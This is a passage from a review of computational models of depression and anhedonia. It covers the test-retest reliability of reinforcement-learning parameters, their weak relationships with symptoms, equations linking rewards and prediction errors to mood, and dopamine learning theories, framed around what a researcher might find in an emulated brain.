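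Parameters from the bandit task have been more reliable. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, tested 50 healthy people twice, two weeks apart, on a version with four options. When the two sessions were fitted separately, reliability was 0.60 for the reward learning rate, 0.63 for the punishment learning rate, 0.52 for reward sensitivity and 0.45 for punishment sensitivity. Fitting the sessions jointly raised these to 0.71, 0.85, 0.68 and 0.64. A fifth parameter, for random lapses, had a reliability of about zero in both analyses. Participants' first-session parameters also predicted their second-session choices better than other people's parameters did.

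The results are less favourable outside the laboratory. In *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments*, Neuser, Kühnel and colleagues (2023) built a game in which players choose between two medicines to fight a virus. They analysed 9,729 rounds from 384 people and found reliabilities between 0.22 and 0.53. They fitted each round separately, without hierarchical fitting, which would have used data from other rounds or players to stabilise the estimates. Pike and colleagues draw a similar contrast with a 2025 paper by Vrizzi and colleagues in *Nature Mental Health*, which also had less encouraging results and did not use hierarchical fitting.

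Averaging many rounds can make up for low reliability in each one. If a single round has a reliability of 0.4 and the fluctuations between rounds are independent, the average of ten rounds has a reliability of about 0.87, but few clinical studies test anyone ten times.

Earlier studies disagree just as widely. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* (Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) lists reliabilities for learning rates from 0.16 to 0.59 in one task, and from −0.20 to 0.95 in another, depending on how the researchers cleaned and fitted the data. The most consistently good results on the list, 0.74 to 0.82, came from a task in which participants stated their predictions, so researchers could calculate the learning rate instead of inferring it from choices. If someone predicts 40, sees an outcome of 70 and changes their prediction to 46, they have moved 6 points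 in response to an error of 30, which is a learning rate of 0.2. A researcher who had located the expectation Q in an emulation could do the same calculation, so direct access might give a steadier learning rate than choices do.

### The same parameter in different tasks

A parameter can be reliable within one task without describing anything general about the person. Pike and colleagues compared parameters meant to measure the same thing in different tasks and found most were unrelated. Learning rates, which appeared in only two of the best-fitting models, did not agree.

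The exceptions were parameters resembling inverse temperature. The strongest relationship, between the bandit and explore tasks, had a correlation of about 0.23, or 0.35 when the team estimated it within a joint model. People who chose consistently in one task were therefore modestly more likely to do so in the other. The team also looked for groups of parameters that rise and fall together, and found one resembling inverse temperature and another resembling sensitivity to reward and effort, but none for learning rate. Grouping the parameters by task fitted the retest data better than grouping them by meaning, although neither fitted well.

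Parameter estimates agree more closely when the tasks are very similar. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 111 people bandit tasks with three and four options, and parameters with the same name correlated at 0.46 to 0.61 across the two tasks. These correlations are about as high as the reliabilities Mkrtchian and colleagues found when they fitted two sessions of the same task separately, so they may be close to the highest that such noisy estimates allow. Parameters from the bandit and explore tasks agreed much less, even in a joint model, which suggests that noise is not the only problem.

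Maria Eckstein and colleagues stated the general conclusion in the title of a 2022 paper, *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*. We should expect this of learning rates, because a low rate suits a task in which the odds never change, while a high rate suits one in which they drift. Someone who adapts well should have different learning rates in the two tasks. If the brain works this way, a researcher looking for the learning rate in an emulation might find a different value for every task.

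That explanation works less well for ρ. If ρ measures how much a person cares about small rewards, it should be fairly similar across tasks with similar stakes. But the fitted ρ also depends on how consistently a person chooses, and some tasks are more confusing than others.

### Relationships with symptoms

To reduce the number of comparisons, Pike and colleagues combined the questionnaire items into four factors, which they named anxiety/low mood, motivation/interest, fatigue and compulsive/intrusive thought. They tested each of five predictions once with a factor and once with a single questionnaire.

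| Prediction | Task | Correlation with factor | p (factor) | p (questionnaire) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher punishment learning rate with depression | Bandit | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| Lower reward sensitivity with depression | Effort | −0.098 | 0.021 | 0.077 |
| Higher effort sensitivity with anhedonia | Effort | −0.040 | 0.351 | 0.649 |
| Lower reward sensitivity with anhedonia | Reward-bias | −0.101 | 0.023 | 0.157 |
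| Lower reward sensitivity with apathy | Effort | −0.016 | 0.716 | 0.385 |

Two of the ten tests reached the usual threshold of 0.05, and the team did not correct for the number of tests. A standard correction would lower the threshold to 0.005, which neither result meets. The team also searched all the other combinations of parameters and symptoms and found nothing that survived correction. The abstract links symptoms to the bandit and effort tasks, but the significant results among the registered predictions came from the effort and reward-bias tasks.

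The most relevant result for anhedonia is the correlation of −0.101 between ρ in the reward-bias task and the motivation/interest factor. Huys and colleagues would predict this direction, but ρ accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the factor. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 53% of people with below-average ρ would have above-average anhedonia, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

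The team then estimated the same relationship inside the model to account for the uncertainty in each person's ρ. The estimate was 0.016 with a standard deviation of 0.427, which is too imprecise to support a relationship or rule one out. Sample size is also a limit, because even with perfect measurement, a study of 500 people would miss a true correlation of 0.1 about four times in ten.

### Other recent samples

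Cheng and colleagues tested people aged 13 to 31 with the original mouth stimuli. They found a slightly smaller response bias in participants with a depressive disorder (p = 0.048), as well as the weaker effect of learned values on the starting point. The groups differed by about 0.2 standard deviations on response bias and 0.3 on the starting-point parameter, by a rough calculation from the test statistics. The study compared the groups on nine measures, and neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for that many comparisons. Learning rate did not differ significantly.

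The results for anhedonia differed from those for diagnosis. In the whole sample, participants with more severe anhedonia gathered evidence about the mouths slightly more slowly (r = −0.09), but they did not differ in any of the reward-related parameters. When the team divided the sample by age, the weaker starting-point effect was associated with diagnosis in the adolescents and with anhedonia in the young adults. These analyses were exploratory and used smaller groups, so the age pattern may be due to chance.

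Sahni, Frey and McCabe (2025), in *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning*, used pictures of puppies as large rewards and pictures of adult dogs as small ones. Their 155 participants, aged 16 to 25, learned which shapes led to puppies and, in a separate block, which shapes required fewer button presses. Those who reported less pleasure from rewards made more random choices in both blocks, which corresponds to a lower β. The correlations were about 0.16 and were not significant after correction for multiple tests, but this is not in the abstract. Learning rates were unrelated to symptoms. Each block had only 25 choices, so the estimates for individuals must have been very noisy.

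Asking participants about the puppies worked better. Those who reported less pleasure in looking forward to things liked the puppies less and wanted to see them less. These correlations were about 0.31 and survived correction. Part of this agreement is unsurprising, since both measures are self-reports.

To maximise the contrast, Ramaswamy and colleagues screened 1,000 people online with two anhedonia questionnaires and selected 111 with high anhedonia and 95 with little or none. The groups did not differ significantly in reward sensitivity, punishment sensitivity or either learning rate. Average reward sensitivity was a little higher in the anhedonic group, at 5.89 compared with 5.53. For each parameter, the data were three to six times as probable if the groups did not differ as if they did.

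Unlike tasks that offer only rewards, this one can help distinguish haphazard choice from reduced interest in rewards. Choosing more haphazardly should reduce the fitted sensitivities to rewards and punishments by the same proportion, whereas caring less about rewards should reduce only reward sensitivity. The ratio between average reward and punishment sensitivity was 1.45 in anhedonic participants and 1.42 in the others, so these averages showed no sign of a selective loss of interest in rewards.

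The study would probably still have missed a small effect. Its sample gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.39 standard deviations, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of 0.215, the gap in inverse temperature found in the pooled studies. The study also had no information about participants' diagnoses or medication.

Simpler measures of behaviour have given stronger results than fitted parameters. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Halahakoon and colleagues, *Reward-Processing Behavior in Depressed Participants Relative to Healthy Volunteers*, which found differences of 0.644 standard deviations in reward bias, 0.352 in reinforcement learning and 0.309 in how people value options. Cheng and colleagues found a gap in response bias only about a third as large as the 0.644. Something about reward seems to change in depression, but a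 weaker bias can have several causes, and researchers have not yet been able to tell from the models which one is responsible.

### Why the relationships might be weak

The parameters may be real but badly measured. Hierarchical and joint models help with this, and Pike and colleagues recommend choosing tasks and models partly for their reliability. Their model for the reward-bias task fitted the choices best, although another had slightly more reliable parameters. But in the effort task, estimating the relationship between depression and reward sensitivity within the model raised it only from 0.098 to 0.111. With an emulation, a researcher could run thousands of trials and remove most of the noise. If the joint model is a fair guide, the researcher would still learn little about a person's depression from a precise measurement of this parameter.

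Another proposed improvement is to use drift diffusion models, which take account of response times as well as choices. Dillon and colleagues found that these models measured people more consistently than "Belief" did, but the advantage is smaller for the parameters that matter here. In the combined model that Cheng and colleagues used, the parameters that have least to do with reward were measured best. The speed of gathering evidence had a recovery correlation of 0.95 and a reliability of 0.85 between the two halves of the task. For the learning rate and the two multipliers that link learned values to choices, recovery was between 0.48 and 0.54 and reliability between 0.46 and 0.67.

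The choice of participants could also hide a relationship. Most people in an online sample have mild symptoms or none, and if reward processing changes only once depression becomes severe, a straight line fitted to the whole sample will be nearly flat. Pike and colleagues accept that their results may not hold in clinical samples. However, Pike and Robinson's meta-analysis included only studies of patients, and it also found small differences. Patients with the same score may also have different underlying problems. If only some of them value rewards less, the average difference will be small even though the change in those patients is large.

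Finally, mood changes, and a parameter that follows it should change too, so high reliability over two weeks would be a bad sign. In the study by Neuser and colleagues, players rated states such as happiness, sadness and stress before each round, and these ratings were about as unstable as the learning parameters. This could mean that the parameters follow mood, or that the two fluctuate independently.

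Questionnaires make this harder to detect because they ask about weeks or even a lifetime, while a task lasts half an hour at most. Suppose someone's ρ is low on bad days and normal on good ones. Two sessions two weeks apart could give very different values, and neither might match a questionnaire about the past few weeks, even if ρ followed the person's mood exactly. Pike and colleagues suggest that the correlation between mood and the parameter within each person may be more relevant, but estimating it would take a lot of data per participant.

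## How models get from reward and prediction errors to mood

The learning equations contain no term for mood. They imply that a learner with low reward sensitivity (ρ) expects less from every option, but not that the learner is sad. To predict whether ρ should follow a person's mood from day to day, researchers need another equation that computes mood from rewards, expectations and prediction errors. They have proposed several, and what someone should look for in an emulated brain depends on which one they use.

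### Happiness as a fading sum of recent events

The standard model comes from Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. They scanned 26 people who made 150 choices between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two possible outcomes. Participants could see what each gamble offered, so they had nothing to learn. After every two or three choices they rated how happy they were at that moment on a slider, which the team scored from 0 to 100. The model's equation for the rating on trial t is

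Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j

Each sum runs over all trials j up to the present one. CR is a guaranteed reward the person chose, EV is the average payoff of a gamble they chose, and RPE is the prediction error, the outcome of the gamble minus that average. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older events count for less. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ give the effect of each kind of event, and w₀ is the person's baseline.

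Suppose w₀ is 50 and the three weights are 5, 4 and 8 points per pound. Someone with no recent events to remember takes a gamble between £0 and £2, which pays £1 on average. If they win, the outcome is £1 better than expected and their happiness is 50 + 4 + 8 = 62. If they get nothing, it is 50 + 4 − 8 = 46, which is below baseline although they have lost no money. Taking a certain £1 would have put them at 50 + 5 = 55.

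In the real data all three weights were positive on average, and prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values. The average γ was 0.61, so a pound received five trials ago had 8% of the effect of a pound received just now. The model explained about 47% of the variation in a person's ratings. Participants' money grew from £20 to £28.51 on average during the session, but they were no happier at the end than at the beginning.

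In another experiment, the team hid the outcomes of half the gambles. A promising gamble raised happiness even when participants never saw the result. When they did see it, the same outcome pleased them less if they had expected more. The model also fitted the ratings of 18,420 people who played a short version on their phones. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an online replication atlas, lists one preregistered replication, from 2021, which mostly confirmed the results.

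Rewards enter the equation in pounds, regardless of how much the person values a pound. Someone with half the usual ρ would value guaranteed rewards, expectations and surprises half as much, so a researcher who fitted the equation to their ratings would find w₁, w₂ and w₃ halved and w₀ unchanged.

In the scans, activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives many dopamine inputs, predicted the next happiness rating when it was measured during choices and outcomes. While participants were considering their rating, activity in the right anterior insula tracked it, but activity in the ventral striatum did not. A researcher who found the prediction errors in an emulation might therefore have found something that changes happiness, but not the happiness itself.

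### Mood that changes the size of rewards

In that model, mood is an end product and affects nothing. Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, proposed that it also changes how large later rewards seem. Their model keeps a running average h of recent prediction errors and squeezes it into a mood m between −1 and 1:

new h = h + η(δ − h)

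m = tanh(h)

Here η sets how quickly the average changes. Mood then enters the prediction error:

δ = f^m × r − Q

The expectation Q follows the usual learning rule. The factor f^m replaces ρ from the basic model, so reward sensitivity can vary with mood. If f is 1, mood has no effect on how large a reward seems. If f is 1.2, a reward seems 20% larger in the best possible mood and about 17% smaller in the worst. If f is below 1, rewards seem smaller in a good mood and larger in a bad one.

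Eldar and Niv simulated a learner that repeatedly received the same reward of 10. With f at 1, the expectation rose to 10 and stayed there, but with f at 1.2, mood and expectation kept rising and falling. Early rewards are pleasant surprises, so mood improves and a reward of 10 starts to seem like nearly 12. Once the expectation rises to match, the surprises stop, mood returns to neutral, and the same reward falls short of the expectation. Disappointment then lowers mood, rewards seem smaller, the expectation drops too far, and ordinary rewards become pleasant surprises again. The 2014 model, in which mood always fades towards the same baseline, does not produce this cycle.

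To test the idea, the two researchers had 56 people learn which slot machines paid 25 cents most often. Each participant then won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune and learned a new set of machines. At the end, participants chose between old and new machines that had paid equally often. Among people whose questionnaire answers suggested unstable moods, winners preferred the machines from after the spin and losers preferred the earlier ones. People with stable moods showed no such bias. The spin did not change participants' estimates of how often each machine paid, which suggests that it changed how much the rewards seemed to be worth. The result was at the threshold of significance (p = 0.05) in both halves of the sample, so it needs a larger replication.

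*Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) explains why a brain might work this way. Rewards often rise and fall together. If three stalls in a market have better fruit than last week, the season has probably turned, and the fourth stall is likely to be better too. By making each reward seem larger, a good mood lets the learner raise its expectations faster than it could by learning about each stall separately.

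### Mood as integrated advantage

Bennett, Davidson and Niv proposed a third account in *A Model of Mood as Integrated Advantage* (2022). In reinforcement learning, the advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the agent would typically get in the same situation:

A = Q(action, situation) − V(situation)

Mood is then a running average of advantage. The agent updates it the same way Eldar and Niv's agent updates h, but with A in place of δ. The agent can use this average to keep changing its behaviour in a direction that has been working.

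Unlike the other two models, this one gives alternatives a role. Suppose someone wins £5 from a gamble that pays £3 on average, then learns that the option they turned down would have paid £20. The prediction error is still +£2, so the 2014 equation predicts a lift in mood. The advantage model predicts a drop if the news makes them think they acted worse than they typically could have. In the 2014 data, adding terms for unchosen options did not improve the model enough to justify the extra parameters. This is slight evidence against a large role for alternatives, but participants never saw how the gambles they rejected would have turned out.

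### Low reward sensitivity and low mood

In models where mood averages prediction errors, valuing rewards less (a lower ρ) makes mood flatter without making it lower. For an option that gives a reward half the time, the expectation settles at about half of ρ. The errors are then +0.5 and −0.5 for someone with a ρ of 1, and +0.25 and −0.25 for someone with a ρ of 0.5. Both sets of errors average zero, so the second person's mood would swing half as far around the same centre.

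A sudden drop in ρ would lower mood until the person came to expect less. If ρ fell from 1 to 0.5 after the expectation had settled at 0.5, the average error would be −0.25 at first. With a learning rate of 0.1, the error would shrink by a tenth on each trial, to about −0.03 after 20 trials.

The 2014 equation allows a lasting effect because expected values and certain rewards raise happiness directly. With a weight of 4 on expected value and a γ of 0.6, repeated gambles worth £1 each on average eventually add 10 points to happiness. Halving ρ would reduce this to 5. So a low ρ could keep mood somewhat lower in a life with many good prospects, but these equations connect it much more directly with emotional flatness than with sadness.

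### Learning, early events and the passage of time

Surprises about money may affect mood only when they are useful for learning. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 healthy people repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. They could see the points on offer for each car, which changed at random, but had to learn each car's chance of winning. In the stable version, one car won 80% of the time throughout, and in the volatile version, the better car switched every 20 races.

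This design separates surprise about the number of points from surprise about winning. If a car with an 80% chance of winning wins 40 points, the expected number was 32, so the reward prediction error is 8. If a car with a 20% chance wins 10 points, the expected number was 2 and the error is also 8. But the surprise about winning is 0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, and participants can learn about the cars only from this surprise.

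Happiness tracked the prediction error about winning more closely than the reward prediction error. A model with the first error fit happiness much better than a model with the second, by 399 points on the Bayesian information criterion in the stable version of the task and 240 in the volatile version. The size of the rewards influenced people's choices but did little to explain their happiness. The evidence that expectations mattered is weaker, because a model that only counted recent wins and losses did about as well overall. It was 34 points worse than the best expectation model in the stable version and 35 points better in the volatile one.

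Blain and Rutledge also found that volatility changed how fast people learned but hardly changed how fast their feelings faded. The average learning rate rose from 0.16 in the stable version to 0.47 in the volatile one, as it should when old results go out of date quickly. The forgetting factor for happiness was 0.59 in the stable version and 0.63 in the volatile one, and feelings did not fade faster in the people whose learning rates rose most. Someone who had located the learning rate in an emulation could therefore not use it to work out how long a disappointment would last.

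*The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood* (Keren et al., 2021) found that early events influenced reported mood more than recent ones did, in both healthy and depressed participants. In its model, a person's expectation is the plain average of every outcome so far, and these expectations contribute to mood. If a win counts as 1 and a blank as 0, a win followed by three blanks gives running averages of 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, while three blanks followed by a win give 0, 0, 0 and 0.25. The early win raises all four averages, but the late win raises only the last. Rutledge's model, which gives recent events more weight, would predict a better mood after the late win.

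Mood also changes when nothing happens. *A highly replicable decline in mood during rest and simple tasks* (Jangraw et al., 2023) pooled data from 19 groups totaling 28,482 participants and found that mood fell by 13.8% after about seven minutes of rest. Under the 2014 equation, the mood of someone who receives and expects nothing should return to baseline and stay there. The prediction-error account could explain the decline if bored people keep expecting something better, but nobody has measured that expectation. Recent models include a term for elapsed time. The decline would matter in an emulation too, because running thousands of trials in one sitting might lower the mood a researcher was trying to measure.

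### Prediction errors and happiness in depression

If depression weakened prediction errors, or the response to them, depressed people's happiness should change less after wins and losses. Rutledge, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors*, tested this by measuring brain responses and happiness ratings.

For the brain scans, 32 patients with moderate depression and 20 healthy people chose between lotteries that could win or lose £1. The better lottery was obvious, and both groups picked it about 97% of the time. An easy task helps because depressed people often do worse on complicated ones, and a weak brain signal might then reflect confusion. Prediction-error signals in the ventral striatum did not differ significantly between the groups and were, if anything, larger in the patients. They were also unrelated to participants'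 answers to a question about anhedonia.

The team used the gambling task to study happiness in 54 depressed people and 20 controls, and then in 1,833 people who played on their phones. In the smaller sample, depressed people's happiness ratings responded to guaranteed rewards, expected values and prediction errors about as much as healthy people's did. On the phones, people with more severe symptoms responded very slightly more to prediction errors (a correlation of 0.05). But the baseline was lower in people with more severe symptoms, with a correlation of −0.54 with one depression questionnaire in the laboratory and −0.30 with another on the phones. Anhedonia scores were also correlated with a lower baseline (−0.25) but were unrelated to the effect of prediction errors (0.04).

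The phone result is fairly precise. The scan results are less so, because groups of 32 and 20 are only large enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Most of the patients were taking antidepressants, and the study excluded people with severe depression. *Treatment-resistant recurrent unipolar and bipolar depression* reports that, in a learning task, patients whose depression had not responded to treatment did have weaker prediction-error signals, by about 0.7 standard deviations, in three regions including the ventral tegmental area and the nucleus accumbens. Borsini and colleagues list several other studies with weakened signals, some of them in tasks that required learning. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that the prediction error itself is intact in moderate depression and that the problem is in how the brain uses it, or that patients misunderstand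 the task. Severity could explain the contrast just as well, since no study has given both kinds of patient both kinds of task.

A much larger study has now qualified the result for happiness. In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that anxiety had hidden an effect of depression. Depression and anxiety scores in their data had a correlation of 0.75. If depression weakens the response to surprises and anxiety strengthens it, an ordinary depression score might show no relationship with that response. They used a statistical model to divide the questionnaire answers of 2,043 people into general distress, a part specific to depression and a part specific to anxiety.

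In the 1,026 people without a diagnosis who did the gambling task, those with higher depression-specific scores responded less to prediction errors. The same was true of 116 patients with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder, with a correlation of −0.22. Anxiety had a smaller, opposite effect, which was significant in only one of the three non-clinical groups when each was analyzed separately and did not appear in the patients. This effect may have been too weak to mask the effect of depression in 2017. A simpler possibility is that ordinary depression scores mostly measure general distress, which would weaken a relationship with the depression-specific part.

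The depression-specific scores were closely related to the anhedonic depression scale that Huys and colleagues had linked to low ρ. But when Wang and colleagues entered all three weights together, only the weight on prediction errors was related to those scores. This looks more like a weak emotional response to surprise than a low ρ. If rewards were worth less to these people, their happiness should also have responded less to guaranteed rewards and expected values. The effect is small, since a correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation between patients.

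Baseline was related to general distress in both samples. A low baseline may therefore reflect distress that depression and anxiety share, and would not show which of them a person has.

### Two agents with the same response

Suppose two emulated people take the gambling test with the same ρ, learning rate and weights on certain rewards, expected values and prediction errors. The first has a baseline happiness of 50 and the second has a baseline of 35. With the weights from the earlier example, a win raises each person's happiness by 12 points, to 62 and 47. A disappointing result lowers it by 4, to 46 and 31. The second person is therefore less happy after a win than the first is at baseline.

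A researcher who inspected only the response to reward would conclude that the two were alike. Their choices would also match, because w₀ appears in neither the learning rule nor the choice rule. Only their happiness ratings would differ. The 2017 study found something close to this in people. *The computational psychiatry of major depressive disorder* (Rutledge, 2018) describes depression as lowering baseline happiness without changing the impact of rewards, although the results from Wang and colleagues suggest that this is not true of every kind of depressive symptom.

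Finding w₀ in a brain would be harder than finding a prediction error, because the model doesn't specify what produces w₀. It is whatever remains after the equation accounts for events in the task. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* treats it as a person's happiness set point, but it could also reflect how someone uses a slider or whether they have a headache. It correlates with questionnaires that people filled in on other days, which suggests that part of it is a lasting state. Something much slower than a sum of recent rewards must maintain that state, because with a γ of 0.61, anything more than ten trials old has almost no effect.

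The baseline may also depend on circumstances. In the car-racing experiment, people with more depressive symptoms had a lower baseline in the volatile version (a correlation of −0.28) but not in the stable one (−0.07). A researcher who tested an emulation only in a stable setting might miss the difference.

### Which comes first

If a researcher found low ρ and low mood in the same brain, the low ρ might have caused the low mood by making good prospects count for less. The low mood might equally have reduced ρ, as in Eldar and Niv's model. Something else, such as illness or poor sleep, might also have caused both.

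Experiments support the idea that reward processing affects mood and that mood affects how people value rewards, at least over minutes. Blain and Rutledge cite a drug study in which raising dopamine levels made small rewards lift happiness about as much as larger ones did, so a change in reward processing can change how people feel. The wheel of fortune is evidence that mood affects valuation, because chance decided who won and the result changed how people valued later rewards. Eldar and Niv acknowledge that the draw could have changed mood and valuation separately.

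The model also limits how much mood could change the apparent size of a reward. Only a quarter of participants had a fitted f above 1.3, and at that value even the worst possible mood would reduce apparent size by 23%. Halving it would take an f of at least 2. The reduction would also tend to reverse, because smaller apparent rewards lower expectations and make later rewards a pleasant surprise. This pattern fits the cycles of bipolar disorder better than a depression that persists for months.

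Treatment studies have not settled whether changes in reward processing cause depression or result from it. In *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change*, the relationship between prediction-error and expected-value signals in the ventral striatum shifted after cognitive behavioural therapy in depressed people with high anhedonia. The evidence was borderline (a one-tailed p of 0.05), and scans before and after treatment can't show whether the signals or the symptoms changed first. Huys and colleagues' suggestion that ρ reflects a person's current state doesn't settle the question either, since both a cause and a consequence of depression could disappear on recovery.

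### Describing anhedonia and explaining it

Even if the direction were settled, most accounts based on parameters would not explain why rewards lost their value. A low ρ in someone with anhedonia expresses mathematically that rewards have less effect on them, which was already clear to anyone who had met them. The number is still useful for comparing people and for ruling out a slow learning rate.

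One possible explanation comes from drive-reduction models, in which a reward is worth the amount by which it brings the body or mind closer to a desired state. Suppose someone is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of safety. Measured as a straight-line distance, their total shortfall is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A meal that removes the whole food deficit reduces the distance to 4, so it is worth 1. For an equally hungry person who already feels safe, the same meal reduces the distance from 3 to 0, so it is worth 3. The frightened person would seem to have a third of the normal reward sensitivity for food, although nothing is wrong with how their brain values food.

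Another explanation is that the person's expectations have changed. The value of a party invitation depends largely on what a person thinks will follow from it. If they have come to associate company with rejection, the invitation loses its value even though they would enjoy a friendly conversation as much as ever. A learning model fitted only to the "reward" offered and the person's low interest in it would give a low ρ.

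Taste tests give some support to these explanations. Amsterdam and colleagues found in 1987 that depressed patients and healthy people rated sucrose solutions as about equally pleasant, and Dichter and colleagues reported much the same in 2010. If anhedonia were a general loss of pleasure, the patients should have enjoyed the sucrose less. Anhedonia scores also often fail to predict how pleasant people find sucrose, which fits the snack ratings Schulz and colleagues collected. Sweetness needs little interpretation, so a person's beliefs about the future have little opportunity to make it less pleasant. The needs account explains these results less well, unless unmet needs reduce the desire for sugar without affecting how pleasant it tastes.

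In an emulation, a normal response to simulated sugar would therefore be poor evidence against anhedonia. A low ρ would not identify the cause, because a frightened person and one who expects rejection could have the same low value. Raising ρ directly would leave the fear or the belief in place.

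## Where the parameters could lie in a brain

Fear or a pessimistic belief can give someone a low fitted reward sensitivity (ρ) even if their reward circuits work normally. A fault in those circuits could also lower ρ, and the fault might lie at any of several points between the tongue and the final choice.

### From a sip of sugar water to a choice

When a thirsty animal drinks sugar water, its taste receptors signal sweetness, while its gut and hormones signal how much the body needs sugar and fluid. A dull sense of taste or a full stomach would make the drink less rewarding, which would look like a lower ρ. But this would affect only food and drink, so a person with either would value money as much as before.

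Other circuits turn these signals into a value. Huys and colleagues connect 'liking' with μ-opioid receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. These receptors respond to the brain's own opioids. They also cite scans showing changes in μ-opioid receptors in the prefrontal cortex of people with depression. If weak opioid signalling makes rewards less pleasant, many kinds of reward should lose value at once. Huys and colleagues therefore suggest that opioid drugs might mainly change ρ, unlike drugs that act on dopamine.

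The value signal then reaches dopamine neurons in the midbrain. According to the standard theory, these neurons subtract the expected reward from the reward received and signal the difference, δ, with a short burst of activity. If the value signal is weak when it arrives, the problem is a low ρ. If the neurons do the subtraction correctly but fire too few spikes for a given difference, the problem is a low prediction-error gain.

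The dopamine neurons release dopamine in the striatum, where neurons from the cortex form synapses with striatal neurons. A release of dopamine can strengthen these synapses and a drop can weaken them, according to *How may the basal ganglia contribute to auditory categorization and speech perception?*. If the strength of the synapses stores the expectation Q, the change after each outcome depends on at least three physical quantities:

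change in Q = d × s × k × δ

The learning rate, ε, is the product of d, the dopamine released per spike; s, the sensitivity of the receptors; and k, the size of the synaptic change that a given receptor signal produces. Halving any one of them halves ε, and reducing each by a fifth has nearly the same effect (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). All four changes would produce almost the same choices.

Finally, circuits in the cortex and striatum compare the options. More random activity there would lower the inverse temperature (β). Huys and colleagues describe their main result as a lower ρ, but Robinson and Chase (2017), in *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, describe it as a higher temperature, meaning noisier choice. The model allows both descriptions, but in a brain they refer to opposite ends of the circuit.

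### Evidence for a prediction-error signal

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded the activity of dopamine neurons. As Starkweather and Uchida, in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*, recount, the recordings closely matched the error signals of temporal-difference learning, a method from computer science. This method updates expectations from moment to moment instead of once per trial. If we ignore any discount for delay, the error at each moment is

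δ = ρr + V_now − V_before

where V_before is the future reward the learner expected a moment ago and V_now is the future reward it expects from here on.

Suppose an animal receives juice worth 1 without warning. The error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once the animal has learned that a tone always precedes the juice, the tone raises its expectation from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 now occurs at the tone. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −1. Dopamine neurons show a similar pattern. They respond at first to the reward and, after learning, to the cue, and they become less active when an expected reward is missing.

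*Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* cites many recordings that support the theory, along with experiments that used light to switch dopamine neurons on or off. Researchers have also fitted learning models directly to the neurons' responses. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* compared six models, with learning rates that were fixed, declined over time or adapted to recent errors, each with or without an extra response to novelty. The model with an adaptive rate and a novelty response accounted for the data. This work comes close to measuring the learning rate, ε, in neurons instead of inferring it from choices, and the fitted rate was not constant.

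The gain may also depend on how much rewards usually vary. An error of 10 points is large if rewards usually vary by 5 points and small if they usually vary by 40. *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* describes evidence that the human midbrain and ventral striatum scale prediction errors relative to this variability, and that people learn faster when rewards vary less. Someone with a healthy brain could therefore have a low gain because they have come to expect erratic rewards.

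### Learning backwards from rewards

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes the main rival to the prediction-error theory. In temporal-difference learning, an animal learns what tends to follow a cue. In the rival theory, a reward prompts the animal to learn what tends to come before it. Suppose a tone sounds 100 times, juice follows it 10 times, and juice never arrives without it. Juice then follows only 10% of the tones, but a tone precedes every delivery of juice. In the rival theory, dopamine signals whether an event is important enough for the brain to learn its cause.

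The strongest recent evidence for the rival theory concerns the learning rate. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, taught thirsty mice that a short tone preceded sugar water. One group waited about 60 seconds between trials and another waited about 600. The 60-second group began licking in response to the tone after 94 trials on average and the 600-second group after 8.8, so the total training time was about the same. Dopamine responses to the tone also appeared after fewer trials in the 600-second group, 3.6 instead of 36.

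The team then kept the tones a minute apart but gave sugar water after only half of them, which doubled the time between rewards. If learning depended on the time between tones, the mice should have needed about 91 rewards to learn. They needed 45, so the amount they learned from each reward seems to grow in proportion to the time since the last one. Standard temporal-difference models have no such rule. When Burke and colleagues compared models of the mice's behaviour, the retrospective model scored 347 on a measure of fit where lower is better, and the temporal-difference model scored 446. A temporal-difference model with the rule added by hand scored 353, so most of the standard model's disadvantage came from lacking that rule.

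The timing of the dopamine dips was also a problem for the standard theory, which predicts that a missing reward should produce a negative error as soon as an animal expects a reward after a tone. In mice that received sugar water half the time, dopamine responses to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, but dips after missing rewards appeared after about 107. Burke and colleagues accept that a temporal-difference model might explain the delay if animals learn that a reward is coming before they learn exactly when.

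The learning rate ε may depend partly on the schedule of rewards. If it rises in proportion to the time between rewards, the same emulated mouse would appear to learn ten times faster from each reward if the researcher left ten times as much simulated time between them. A low ε in a depressed animal would then mean little unless the healthy animal had received rewards at the same intervals.

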